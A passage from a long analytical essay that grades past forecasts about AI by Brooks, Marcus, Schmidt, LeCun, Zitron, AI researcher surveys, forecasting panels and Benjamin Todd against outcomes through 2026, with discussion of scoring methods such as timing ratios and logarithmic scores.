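A "no earlier than" forecast is correct if the event has not happened by the stated year, even if it never happens. Brooks's forecast for electric cars therefore counts as a success, though he now calls it wildly optimistic. He also gave some events a latest year, and those forecasts can also fail if the event happens late. Language models became popular in 2023, within the period he gave, and SpaceX carried astronauts into orbit in 2020, as he expected. But a second American company did not do so until 2024, two years late, and the frequent tourist flights he forecast have not begun.

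He correctly predicted when the next big thing in AI would come and that its key idea would already have been published. The paper behind today's language models had appeared in June 2017. He admits he did not know it would be language models, and as late as 2023 he guessed that it might be a hybrid of neural and symbolic methods. He may have judged his prediction about an agent with long-term memory too harshly. He argues that a language model remembers only the text in front of it, but ChatGPT has been able to store notes about its users since 2024.

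Brooks most clearly underestimated driverless taxis. He said a service like Waymo's would take at least 14 years, but Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco after about six and a half, a timing ratio below 0.5. He acknowledges that the service "looks and feels" like the one he described, though he complains that it rarely drops him at his door. He does not accept that it is driverless, because the cars call on remote staff when unsure what to do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, the cars met about 7,000 dark traffic lights and sent so many requests for confirmation that some cars blocked junctions while waiting for replies.

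His 2018 forecast did not rule out remote help, though he says everyone at the time understood "driverless" to exclude it. In mid-2026 he relaxed the definition for his forecast about 50 cities and agreed to count services like Waymo's. This was generous, since it made the forecast easier to refute. But if he applied the same rule to the San Francisco service, his 2032 date would be eight years too late.

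His newer forecasts about taxis have also had problems. In January 2026 he wrote that only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox mattered in the United States and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. By November, Tesla was running driverless taxis in eight cities. He had expected Waymo to reach ten cities in 2026, and it reached 15. Waymo would have to more than triple that number by the end of 2027 to refute his forecast about 50 cities, so he is likely to be right, but he declared himself right 18 months before the deadline.

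Even so, he did far better than the car industry. He had collected 20 forecasts about self-driving cars, mostly by executives, as they stood in 2017. By his grading, all 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 had failed. The test is fairer than most because he fixed the list before anyone knew the outcomes, but he also graded it himself, using his own strict definition of driverless.

Brooks stays within subjects he knows, unlike Luu's futurists, who applied their big ideas to everything. In 2018 he almost included a prediction of when Bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he had no expertise in currency prices. His five latest predictions, for the decade to 2036, are looser than those of 2018. One is that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands. He adds that it could improve markedly and still be pathetic, which will make the prediction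 hard to grade.

### Marcus's yearly lists

Marcus publishes numbered forecasts each New Year and grades the previous year's. *25 AI Predictions for 2025* begins with seven he had made for 2024: seven to ten models at the level of GPT-4, no massive advance, price wars, little lasting advantage for any company, no robust cure for hallucinations (false statements that models make up), modest corporate adoption and modest profits. He judged all seven "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024.

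Marcus asked a critic to check his forecasts. The critic compared each forecast with its opposite, judged which looked truer in hindsight, and awarded 3.25 points out of seven. More than 20 models had reached GPT-4's level, and the critic thought that models trained to reason step by step, such as o3, were the biggest advance in years. Marcus found this uncharitable and replied that nearly everybody had expected GPT-5 to arrive soon, while he had taken a risk by predicting it would not.

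Marcus had forecast "no massive advance", adding "no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5" in brackets. The bracketed prediction was right when prediction markets expected otherwise. In January 2024, traders put the chance of GPT-5 before January 2025 at 76 percent, but OpenAI did not release it until August 2025. However, the critic graded "no massive advance", which is a different prediction. Marcus did concede other errors, saying he had been "flat out wrong about investors", who kept funding OpenAI at rising valuations, and that AI-generated misinformation had done less harm than he feared.

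Marcus's list for 2025 had 17 forecasts made with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. A year later he counted 16 of the 17 as correct. They included no AGI, continued hallucinations, unreliable agents, few or no radiologists replaced, driverless cars in only a modest number of cities, and less than 10 percent of the workforce replaced by AI. Nearly all were forecasts that existing conditions would last another year. One reader showed how little this committed him to by rewriting the list as an enthusiast might, with AGI possible as soon as 2026.

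Some of his less confident forecasts were riskier. He wrote that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of big AI companies started to fall, but OpenAI's kept rising. His score of 16 out of 17 excludes this forecast because it covers only the confident ones.

Marcus predicted that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027, that home robots would be "all demo and very little product", that work on alternatives to language models would increase, and that a growing backlash would make AI an issue in the 2026 American midterm elections. He also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year the bubble peaked. That looks doubtful, because OpenAI and Anthropic together had revenue of $100 billion a year by July 2026, according to Todd. Marcus expected his 2026 list to do worse than the last one, because he thought the field had become more open to new ideas and so harder to predict.

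Marcus's yearly lists rest on his older claim that making models bigger would stop producing worthwhile gains. In 2022 he wrote that deep learning was hitting a wall, and he told Hoffmann, in *‘Not on the Best Path’*, that language models had reached a "point of diminishing returns". Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, argued that about half a trillion dollars had gone into the idea that scale alone would produce AGI, and that the idea had failed. His view gained support when GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025. Other critics pointed out that GPT-5 was only slightly better than o3 but far better than GPT-4, which put it on the existing trend.

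Marcus can fairly say that "pure" scaling ended, because companies began training models to reason as well as to predict text. But a reader who concluded from his advice that AI would improve more slowly would have been badly wrong. On FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, the best score rose from 40 percent at the end of 2025 to 94 percent by September 2026.

### Bets with Musk and Brundage

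Marcus first challenged Musk to a bet in 2022, after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Marcus proposed five tests, including explaining a film, cooking in any kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, and would have lost if AI passed three of them by the end of 2029. Musk did not reply, although other people added money until the stake reached $500,000 and Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet alongside Kurzweil's with Kapor (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

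*Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* describes a bet that did go ahead, between Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage will give $20,000. The tasks include the easier ones from 2022, but also writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. At these odds, the bet makes sense for Brundage only if he thinks his chance of winning is above about 91 percent.

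In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. They also gave a 96 percent chance that, before 2030, AI would achieve more than two of the tasks he had proposed in 2022, which would have lost him the bet he offered Musk. The odds differed because the bet offered to Musk required AI to manage fewer tasks and allowed two more years.

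Jessicata marked Marcus's forecast for 2025 about these ten tasks correct, though in *2025 in AI predictions* she thought AI could perhaps do the reading comprehension task. In September 2026 Marcus put the number solved so far at "approximately zero". That looks too low, because one of the tasks is to turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check, and AI systems now do this for long and difficult proofs. A strict judge could object that the task asks for arbitrary proofs and that nobody has tried them all.

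### Schmidt's mathematics forecast

Marcus's worst forecast was about mathematics. In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) discussed a neural network that still made mistakes when multiplying large numbers after training on 50 million arithmetic problems. He wrote that its accuracy would be great for free throws in basketball but was poor for multiplication. He concluded that such models don't truly understand multiplication, no matter how much training data they get.

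In April 2025 Eric Schmidt expressed a very different view, which he attributed to the industry as a whole. In a talk transcribed as *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he said that within a year AI would match the best graduate students in mathematics and replace the vast majority of programmers. The prediction about programmers was wrong. In July he made a bolder forecast about mathematics, which Marcus called "pure fantasy".

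In September 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. By October it had settled hundreds of other important open questions in mathematics, and Todd names Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw this. Many others made the same error as Marcus. Todd had given only a 7 percent chance of such a result by the end of 2027, and most AI researchers had expected it decades later.

Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, objected that OpenAI had released results that October without describing its method, its system's design or how often the system failed. Without these details, nobody could tell whether the system was a step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs, in a field where a computer can verify every answer.

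Marcus's complaint about secrecy is reasonable, and it bears on whether the same methods will work outside mathematics. It doesn't support his reply to Schmidt, which was about mathematics, because a proof that has passed a checker is correct however the model found it. Marcus has a better claim to credit for the method. He had long argued for joining neural networks to symbolic systems, and a proof checker is a symbolic system. He had also listed the rise of such hybrids among his medium-confidence forecasts for 2025. But he had taken failures at multiplication as a sign of what models could never do in mathematics, and they turned out to be a poor guide, just as mathematicians' ability isn't measured by whether they can reliably multiply five-digit numbers in their heads.

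### LeCun on language models

LeCun objects that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that if you put an object on a table and push the table, the object obviously moves, but that no text explains this. He said even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it. Within about a year, models trained on text were correctly answering that the object would move.

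He also offered a mathematical argument. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model gets one token in a thousand wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost none. LeCun concluded in 2023 that models that generate text one token at a time were doomed. The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the model can never recover from a mistake. Newer models check their work and correct errors. In April 2026 the best of them had an 80 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours. Such tasks involve a great deal of text, so under the formula that success rate would require a far lower error rate than LeCun had in mind.

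The fairest test of LeCun's view will remain open until January 2030. At Davos in January 2025, he predicted that the current approach would last three to five years, and that within five years nobody in their right mind would use language models as the central part of an AI system. Nearly two years later, language models are still the core of the leading systems, though a much better approach could replace them quickly. LeCun believes that machines will reach human-level intelligence by learning from video and interaction, and he could be right about that even if he is wrong about language models.

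### Zitron and the business of AI

Zitron's forecasts are about money, so company accounts can settle many of them. Luu graded him in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* (2026), starting with a talk from November 2024. In that talk, Zitron said that Meta was "kind of a dying company" and that Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow and were forcing AI into their products out of desperation.

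| Company | Revenue in 2024 | Revenue in 2025 | First half of 2026 | Operating profit, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $165 billion | $201 billion | $117 billion, up 30% on a year earlier | $69 billion to $83 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $350 billion | $403 billion | $230 billion, up 23% | $112 billion to $129 billion |
| Microsoft | $262 billion | $305 billion | $173 billion, up 18% | $118 billion to $143 billion |

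Luu notes that someone could still argue that Meta is dying and hasn't died yet. A better objection is that Meta's costs are growing quickly, since its operating profit rose only 10 percent in the first half of 2026 while its revenue rose 30 percent. But Zitron raised a different worry, that the company could not grow.

Luu mostly criticises Zitron's reasoning. Zitron supported the claim about Meta with an outside estimate that fewer people were visiting Facebook, though Meta's own figures showed no lasting decline. He blamed Google's supposed decline on one executive's damage to its search engine, though Google could have grown through YouTube and its cloud business even if search had not grown. Luu has worked at Google and has a few investments in young companies, but no large stake in AI. He had also criticised Kurzweil just as severely. Zitron does not seem to have published a reply.

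Zitron also made claims about the technology. A forum user, simianwords, collected several from 2024. In one, Zitron said he saw no sign that transformers, the design behind language models, could do much more than they already did. Models that reason step by step, which appeared that autumn, use the same design. Zitron also expected price competition to hold back OpenAI's revenue, which reached about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025.

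Zitron has also forecast a crash. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* lists six times within about two years when he announced that the bubble was about to burst, and criticises him for changing his arguments but not his conclusion. A crash may still come. In August 2025 Fortune (2025) described worrying signs, such as share prices detached from earnings and enormous spending on data centres. If AI shares collapse in 2027, his warnings will look prescient, but someone who sold in 2024 on his advice will have missed years of growth. His repeated warnings should be judged by the same standard as Musk's annual promises of a self-driving Tesla.

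### Output and jobs

The sceptics' forecasts have done best on AI's effects on the wider economy. In early September 2026 Marcus cited new figures from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco showing weaker productivity growth than during the internet boom of the 1990s. Todd, who thinks most people underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment so far. Fortune reported that spending on data centres added as much to American economic growth as consumer spending in the first half of 2025, but that growth came from building the computers, and the sceptics' doubts concern the gains from using them.

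Revenue alone doesn't prove the sceptics wrong. One sceptic pointed out that video games earn a lot of money without automating anyone's job. The comparison is weak because people buy games for fun, while companies pay for programming agents to get work done. By 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at several companies, so sceptics who had doubted it would be useful to programmers were wrong, even if employment figures had not yet changed.

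These successes distinguish the sceptics from Schmidt and Musk, but not from most forecasters. Todd reports that other forecasters had also expected little change in GDP and jobs by now. Being right about radiologists doesn't distinguish the sceptics either. When Marcus featured Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists most prominently in *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, it was already clear that hospitals still needed them. Brooks's forecasts about driverless cars are more impressive because he published them when much of the industry was promising the opposite.

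### Scoring a forecast that something will not happen

Most events that people forecast don't happen in any given year, so somebody who says "not this year" will usually be right. A forecast of "never" has no deadline, so it can turn out wrong but can't be confirmed. Dreyfus's remarks about what digital computers could not do failed in this way, but Lighthill's phrase "as remote as ever" did not, because he was describing the present. Counting correct forecasts therefore favours cautious annual forecasters over people who say "never", regardless of how well either understands AI.

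Scoring each forecast against what other people expected at the time solves the first problem. Suppose a breakthrough arrives in the tenth year, and every January the crowd gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving that year. The table shows how many bits each person gained or lost relative to the crowd over the ten years, using the logarithmic score.

| Forecaster | Chance given each year | Years called correctly | Score against the crowd |
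|---|---|---|---|
| Firm sceptic | 1% | 9 of 10 | −2.1 |
| Crowd | 10% | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| Enthusiast | 60% | 1 of 10 | −7.9 |

The firm sceptic was right nine times out of ten but still did worse than the crowd, because a 1 percent forecast scores very badly when the event happens. The enthusiast did far worse. If the breakthrough had taken thirty years, the sceptic would have finished 0.7 bits ahead.

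Marcus gave no percentages, but assuming some shows which of his forecasts matter. If he was 80 percent sure that GPT-5 would not appear in 2024, he scored 1.7 bits better than the market, which had given that outcome only 24 percent. If he is 95 percent sure of beating Brundage, winning will put him just 0.2 bits ahead of Metaculus, while losing will put him 1.8 bits behind. If "pure fantasy" meant a 1 percent chance, he scored 2.8 bits worse than Todd, who had said 7 percent and thought himself woefully wrong. Marcus's 16 correct forecasts for 2025 would add little to his score, since most people would have agreed with nearly all of them.

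"Never" can earn credit in the same way if the grader treats it as a low probability for every future date. A sceptic who is 95 percent sure that something will never happen must be at least 95 percent sure that it won't happen in the next ten years. If a rival gives it an even chance in that time, the sceptic gains at least 0.9 bits on the rival if it doesn't happen and loses at least 3.3 bits if it does.

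Brooks's "no earlier than" forecasts omit how likely he thought the event was soon after the date he named. Without that, a grader cannot tell a forecaster who expected electric cars to reach 30 percent of sales in 2027 from one who expected it in 2060. No one can score Zitron's claim that a company is dying until he gives a date for it.

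## Surveys and panels that put the same questions to different groups

Survey respondents answer questions chosen by the organiser, whereas Musk, Marcus and Brooks chose which questions to answer and published their answers to make a point. Respondents may never have stated an opinion in public, so their replies show what informed people without a reputation to defend expected at the time.

Surveys of this kind go back at least to a poll Michie reported in the 1970s. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) found that the median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Nobody can check those answers yet. Later surveys are more useful because they also included questions about nearer, more specific events.

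### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace, who found the mistake in Armstrong and Sotala's paper, has led four large surveys of AI researchers for AI Impacts, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, her team wrote in 2023 to about 20,000 people, everyone it could reach who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15 percent, took part. To avoid attracting mainly people with strong opinions, the team paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so most were not campaigners on either side.

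*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely to reply to the survey and expected human-level AI eleven years sooner than the rest. A complete sample would probably have given a somewhat earlier date.

In 2016, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones, such as folding laundry or writing a high-school essay. Alexander graded their median dates in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023. AI had reached six milestones sooner than the researchers expected, and six were late. He judged their date for the high-school essay, 2023, exactly right.

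The timing of the count, and not only the researchers' judgement, helped to produce the even split. The researchers had placed all six of the milestones counted as early in 2026, the round "ten years" answer that they gave for 15 of the 32. By 2023 a forecast of 2026 could have proved too cautious, but it could not yet have proved too hopeful. Alexander's tables are also inconsistent about whether AI had reached two of the six, transcribing varied accents and building a 3-D model from a video. Levermore (2023), who scored the same milestones for AI Impacts, found that AI had moved faster than the researchers expected in writing and programming, and more slowly in games and robotics.

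The forecasts in the 2022 survey were much worse. About 740 researchers, most of them new, answered the same questions, and by Alexander's count nine milestones came sooner than they expected and none came later. None could have come later, because the earliest date they gave for any milestone was 2024. But some individual forecasts were very poor. The researchers expected a program good enough to win the World Series of Poker to arrive in 2027, although one had beaten a former champion in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five more milestones, which they had placed four to ten years away. The best of those five forecasts has a timing ratio of only about 0.06.

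Alexander suspects that many respondents did not use their expertise at all, and gave a date about six years away to express that a problem is hard but solvable. Such people would say 2022 in a 2016 survey and 2028 in a 2022 survey. If the event happened in 2023, the first group would look prescient and the second foolish, though both reasoned the same way. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone's date moved three years later, halfway between the six years this habit would produce and the zero a fixed prediction would produce.

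ChatGPT and its successors then abruptly changed the general forecast. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The date at which researchers gave this even odds moved from 2061 to 2060 between 2016 and 2022, then jumped to 2047 in 2023. Yet their dates for the 32 specific milestones moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. If the researchers had based the general date on what they expected machines to be able to do, the two forecasts should have moved together. The 13-year jump probably owed a good deal to the mood of that year.

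Their forecasts about mathematics have turned out to be the least accurate in the series. In the December 2024 survey that Todd reports, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. AI solved one of these, on the motion of fluids, in September 2026, and another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

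| Survey | Event | Date with even odds | Timing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | New theorems fit for a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 0.2 or less |
| 2022 | The same | 2037 | 0.3 or less |
| 2023 | A long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium problem | about 2050 | 0.1 |
| December 2024 | The same | about 2054 | 0.06 |

The last two rows fit Alexander's explanation. In 2023 and again at the end of 2024, researchers predicted that the event was a little under thirty years away, while the actual time remaining fell from three years to less than two. If anything, the ratios understate the researchers' error, because AI Impacts counted a task as feasible once a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried.

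Other groups also missed this, though by less. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), only 17 forecasters gave predictions, with a median of December 2035 and a 26.5 percent chance of a date before 2030. Their question was stricter, requiring the AI to work alone and a journal to publish the proof. The researchers' error is therefore partly specific to them and partly a general failure to foresee how fast AI would progress in mathematics.

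### How wording changes the answer

Grace's team asked about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second should happen no later than the first. But in 2023, respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116.

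Grace and colleagues don't know why. The people who were asked about occupations had just considered four jobs, including surgeon and lorry driver, and had named one they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking through these examples may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Some may have taken "occupation" to include physical work, or estimated when employers would actually replace people, though the question told them to consider only feasibility.

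A smaller change to the question also affected the answers. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities and had to name the year by which an event would be, for instance, 50 percent likely. The other half received fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and had to give the probability for each. For high-level machine intelligence, the first method produced a median wait of 17 years and the second 34. The published figure of 2047 weights both equally. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the analyst also has to decide how to fit a curve through each person's three answers and then how to combine the curves.

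These choices will affect any later verdict on the researchers. Suppose human-level AI arrives in 2035, twelve years after the 2023 survey.

| Version of the question | Forecast wait | Timing ratio if AI arrives in 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, respondents name the year | 17 years | 0.7 |
| Every task, published figure | 24 years | 0.5 |
| Every task, respondents name the probability | 34 years | 0.4 |
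| Every occupation | 93 years | 0.1 |

The researchers would be too cautious under all four versions, but reasonably close under one and far off under another. Comparing a futurist's date with "what researchers expected" therefore means little unless both answered the same question in the same form.

Wording probably has less effect on people who have already made up their minds. Alexander draws a comparison with a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported military service by "gays" than by "homosexuals". He argues that the wording would have mattered only to people with no clear opinion, not to campaigners or bigots. If that holds for AI, a committed forecaster's date should stay the same from one form of the question to the next, though it could still be wrong by decades, as Simon's and Good's were.

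### Steinhardt's contest and the AI Digest survey

Contests give people a reason to take more care. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, offered professional forecasters prize money for predicting scores on several benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for school students, on which the best model at the time scored about 7 percent. The forecasters expected 12.7 percent by June 2022. That month Google's model Minerva reached 50.3 percent, a score they had not expected until 2025. Steinhardt had thought even 2025 was surprisingly early. The timing ratio for reaching 50 percent is about 0.2.

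They also underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge, forecasting a score of 57 percent when the best model reached 67.5 percent. But they slightly overestimated progress on recognizing images deliberately altered to fool the model. An analyst at Open Philanthropy found a similar mix in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated other measures, such as the growth of computing power and the number of research papers.

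Forecasters who already believed in fast progress did much better on the same kind of question. The blog AI Digest collected predictions about 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 (Dean and Lifland, 2025, *AI 2025 Forecasts*). Dean and Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, chose events that would matter if AI began to speed up its own development. AI Digest recruited mainly through social media and its newsletter, and the respondents were an unusual group. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10 percent chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

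Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, graded their median answers. The last column below shows the forecast gain as a percentage of the actual gain, so a figure under 100 percent means the forecast was too low.

| Question, for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast gain as share of actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems (1 is an expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
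| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 127% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath, very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | over 600% |

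Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The FrontierMath forecast benefited from lucky timing, because OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored about 24 percent, while the survey was open. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* (2025) shows that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low when 2025 began. The Cybench forecast was wrong partly because respondents expected companies to hide high scores on this test of hacking skill, since such scores might alarm regulators.

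Respondents underestimated revenue more than any other measure. The starting figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, was out of date, but that explains only part of the gap. Many respondents assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in the year. Even threefold growth from the corrected figure of $6.4 billion would have given $19.2 billion, and actual growth was nearly fivefold.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median estimates were 60 percent for cybersecurity, 30 percent for biological, chemical and similar weapons, and 65 percent for models acting on their own. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The medians have a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as 50 percent each time would have scored. Respondents were most wrong about the weapons rating, where they doubted that a model could usefully help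 a beginner make a biological weapon.

Epoch AI also asked respondents when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Both groups read the same newsletter, and most members of both expected enormous change within fifteen years, so this compares enthusiasts who differ slightly on timing.

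Ajeya Cotra, whose biological anchors forecast had been far too slow, finished third in the contest but was later surprised again by the pace of progress. In January 2026 she forecast that by the end of the year the best model would have a 50 percent success rate on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited the forecast in March, when METR's estimate for a new Claude model was already about 12 hours, up from five. The estimate was very uncertain, with a range from 5 to 66 hours, but she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She had set it only slightly above the long-run trend because she wasn't sure the recent, faster trend would last.

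Most of these people were also overconfident. Nicholas Carlini, who researches AI security, put a forecasting quiz on his website and asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure would contain the answer. Their ranges were too narrow, so the answer fell outside them more than one time in ten. People with any view of AI can make this mistake, since a range can be too narrow around a date that is too early or too late.

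### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, set up a larger and more varied panel in 2025. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 had already compared specialists with superforecasters, who are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions a year or so ahead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The institute plans to continue for three years to see how the same people change their minds.

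Panelists answer most questions with a number or a date and attach probabilities. When an event is hard to judge, the institute sometimes asks them to predict what the panel itself will conclude. For AGI, they estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree before 2100 that it exists. The definition requires a system on sale to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost.

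This method lets a panel settle questions that have no other judge, but its results are easy to misreport. In the first round, the institute described three levels of AI progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the best match for events. It then presented the answers as the probability of each level, including 28 percent for slow progress. The two quantities can differ. Someone who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it slow, would answer 25 percent for "slow" while believing its probability is zero. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticized how the institute had worded and reported the question. After several critics explained the error, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

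*A major flaw* also cites an earlier survey the institute published in 2023. When the institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 percent. When it asked for the chance in the form "1 in X" and gave examples of rare events, the answers were about 750,000 times lower.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey round from April and May 2026 that repeated a question from the summer of 2025. Panelists rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards rate 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's hardly changed. In 2025 superforecasters most often expected AI to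 be a "technology of the decade", and in 2026 a technology of the century.

The panel's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, assuming it comes before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2047. These dates are hard to reconcile with the same people's answers about software. The median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour programming tasks with 80 percent success by 2028. The experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037. The experts and superforecasters may think, as people who expect slow adoption would, that software is a poor guide to other occupations.

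The panel's shortest-term forecast went out of date almost at once. When the round opened on 20 April, the longest tasks that a model could do with 80 percent success took a person 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the round closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, close to what the panel had expected after about eight months of progress.

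### Good Judgment's objection

In February 2026 the institute published panelists' forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test in which programs and people forecast the same kinds of events. The median forecast was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected to that word. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in software not being able to replace them, but its complaint about the summary is well founded. Many of those who gave early dates had also said that an early win would mean little. The human score to beat came from a single exercise in 2024, and the software answered different questions, so comparing the two required a statistical adjustment. Many questions were about weather, sport or share prices,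 where access to data matters more than judgement. Developers also enter so many programs that one might eventually beat the human score by luck. The institute's full report included these caveats, but its blog summary reduced them to a remark that the significance was "debated".

A person who thinks a benchmark is easy will forecast that AI passes it soon, so an early date can reflect doubt about the test rather than confidence in AI generally.

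Even the early predicted dates proved too late. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI programs had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports this and reverses his view of a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now works with a company that makes forecasting software, but the results don't depend on his opinion. In August, programs held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus competition. By November, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI equalled or beat the best people on traditional forecasting questions. The superforecasters, who had the most to lose, had made the closest predictions.

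### Todd's comparison

Benjamin Todd joined the panel in August 2025, and in October 2026 he compared its forecasts, his own and those of company heads with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, that experts had also underestimated it but by less, and that company heads had expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

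| Question | What people forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most others lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard programming problems, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, well above the average of any group | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Software tasks done with 80% success, end of 2026 | most people 3 hours, Todd 6 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
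| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | most people 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on output and jobs by now | most people expected none | none |

Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. It predicted that the leading company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies combined by the end of 2026 may have been too high.

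He gives two reasons for his own errors, and both probably apply to other people. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and forecasters could not tell whether that would last, so many predicted a pace halfway between the old trend and the new one. He had also treated each percentage point on a benchmark as equally hard to gain. On a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as one from 10 to 20, so someone who sees a score rise by two points and expects another two will badly underestimate the next gain.

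Todd's rule for company heads is that if one of them says something will happen in six months, it will probably happen in six to 18, a timing ratio between 1 and 3. The rule fits most of the recent forecasts about software, including Altman's and Amodei's. Musk's promises about cars have run much later than that, so the rule is unsuitable for machines that have to work in the physical world. Todd also derived the rule from the statements it describes, so it has not been tested on new forecasts.

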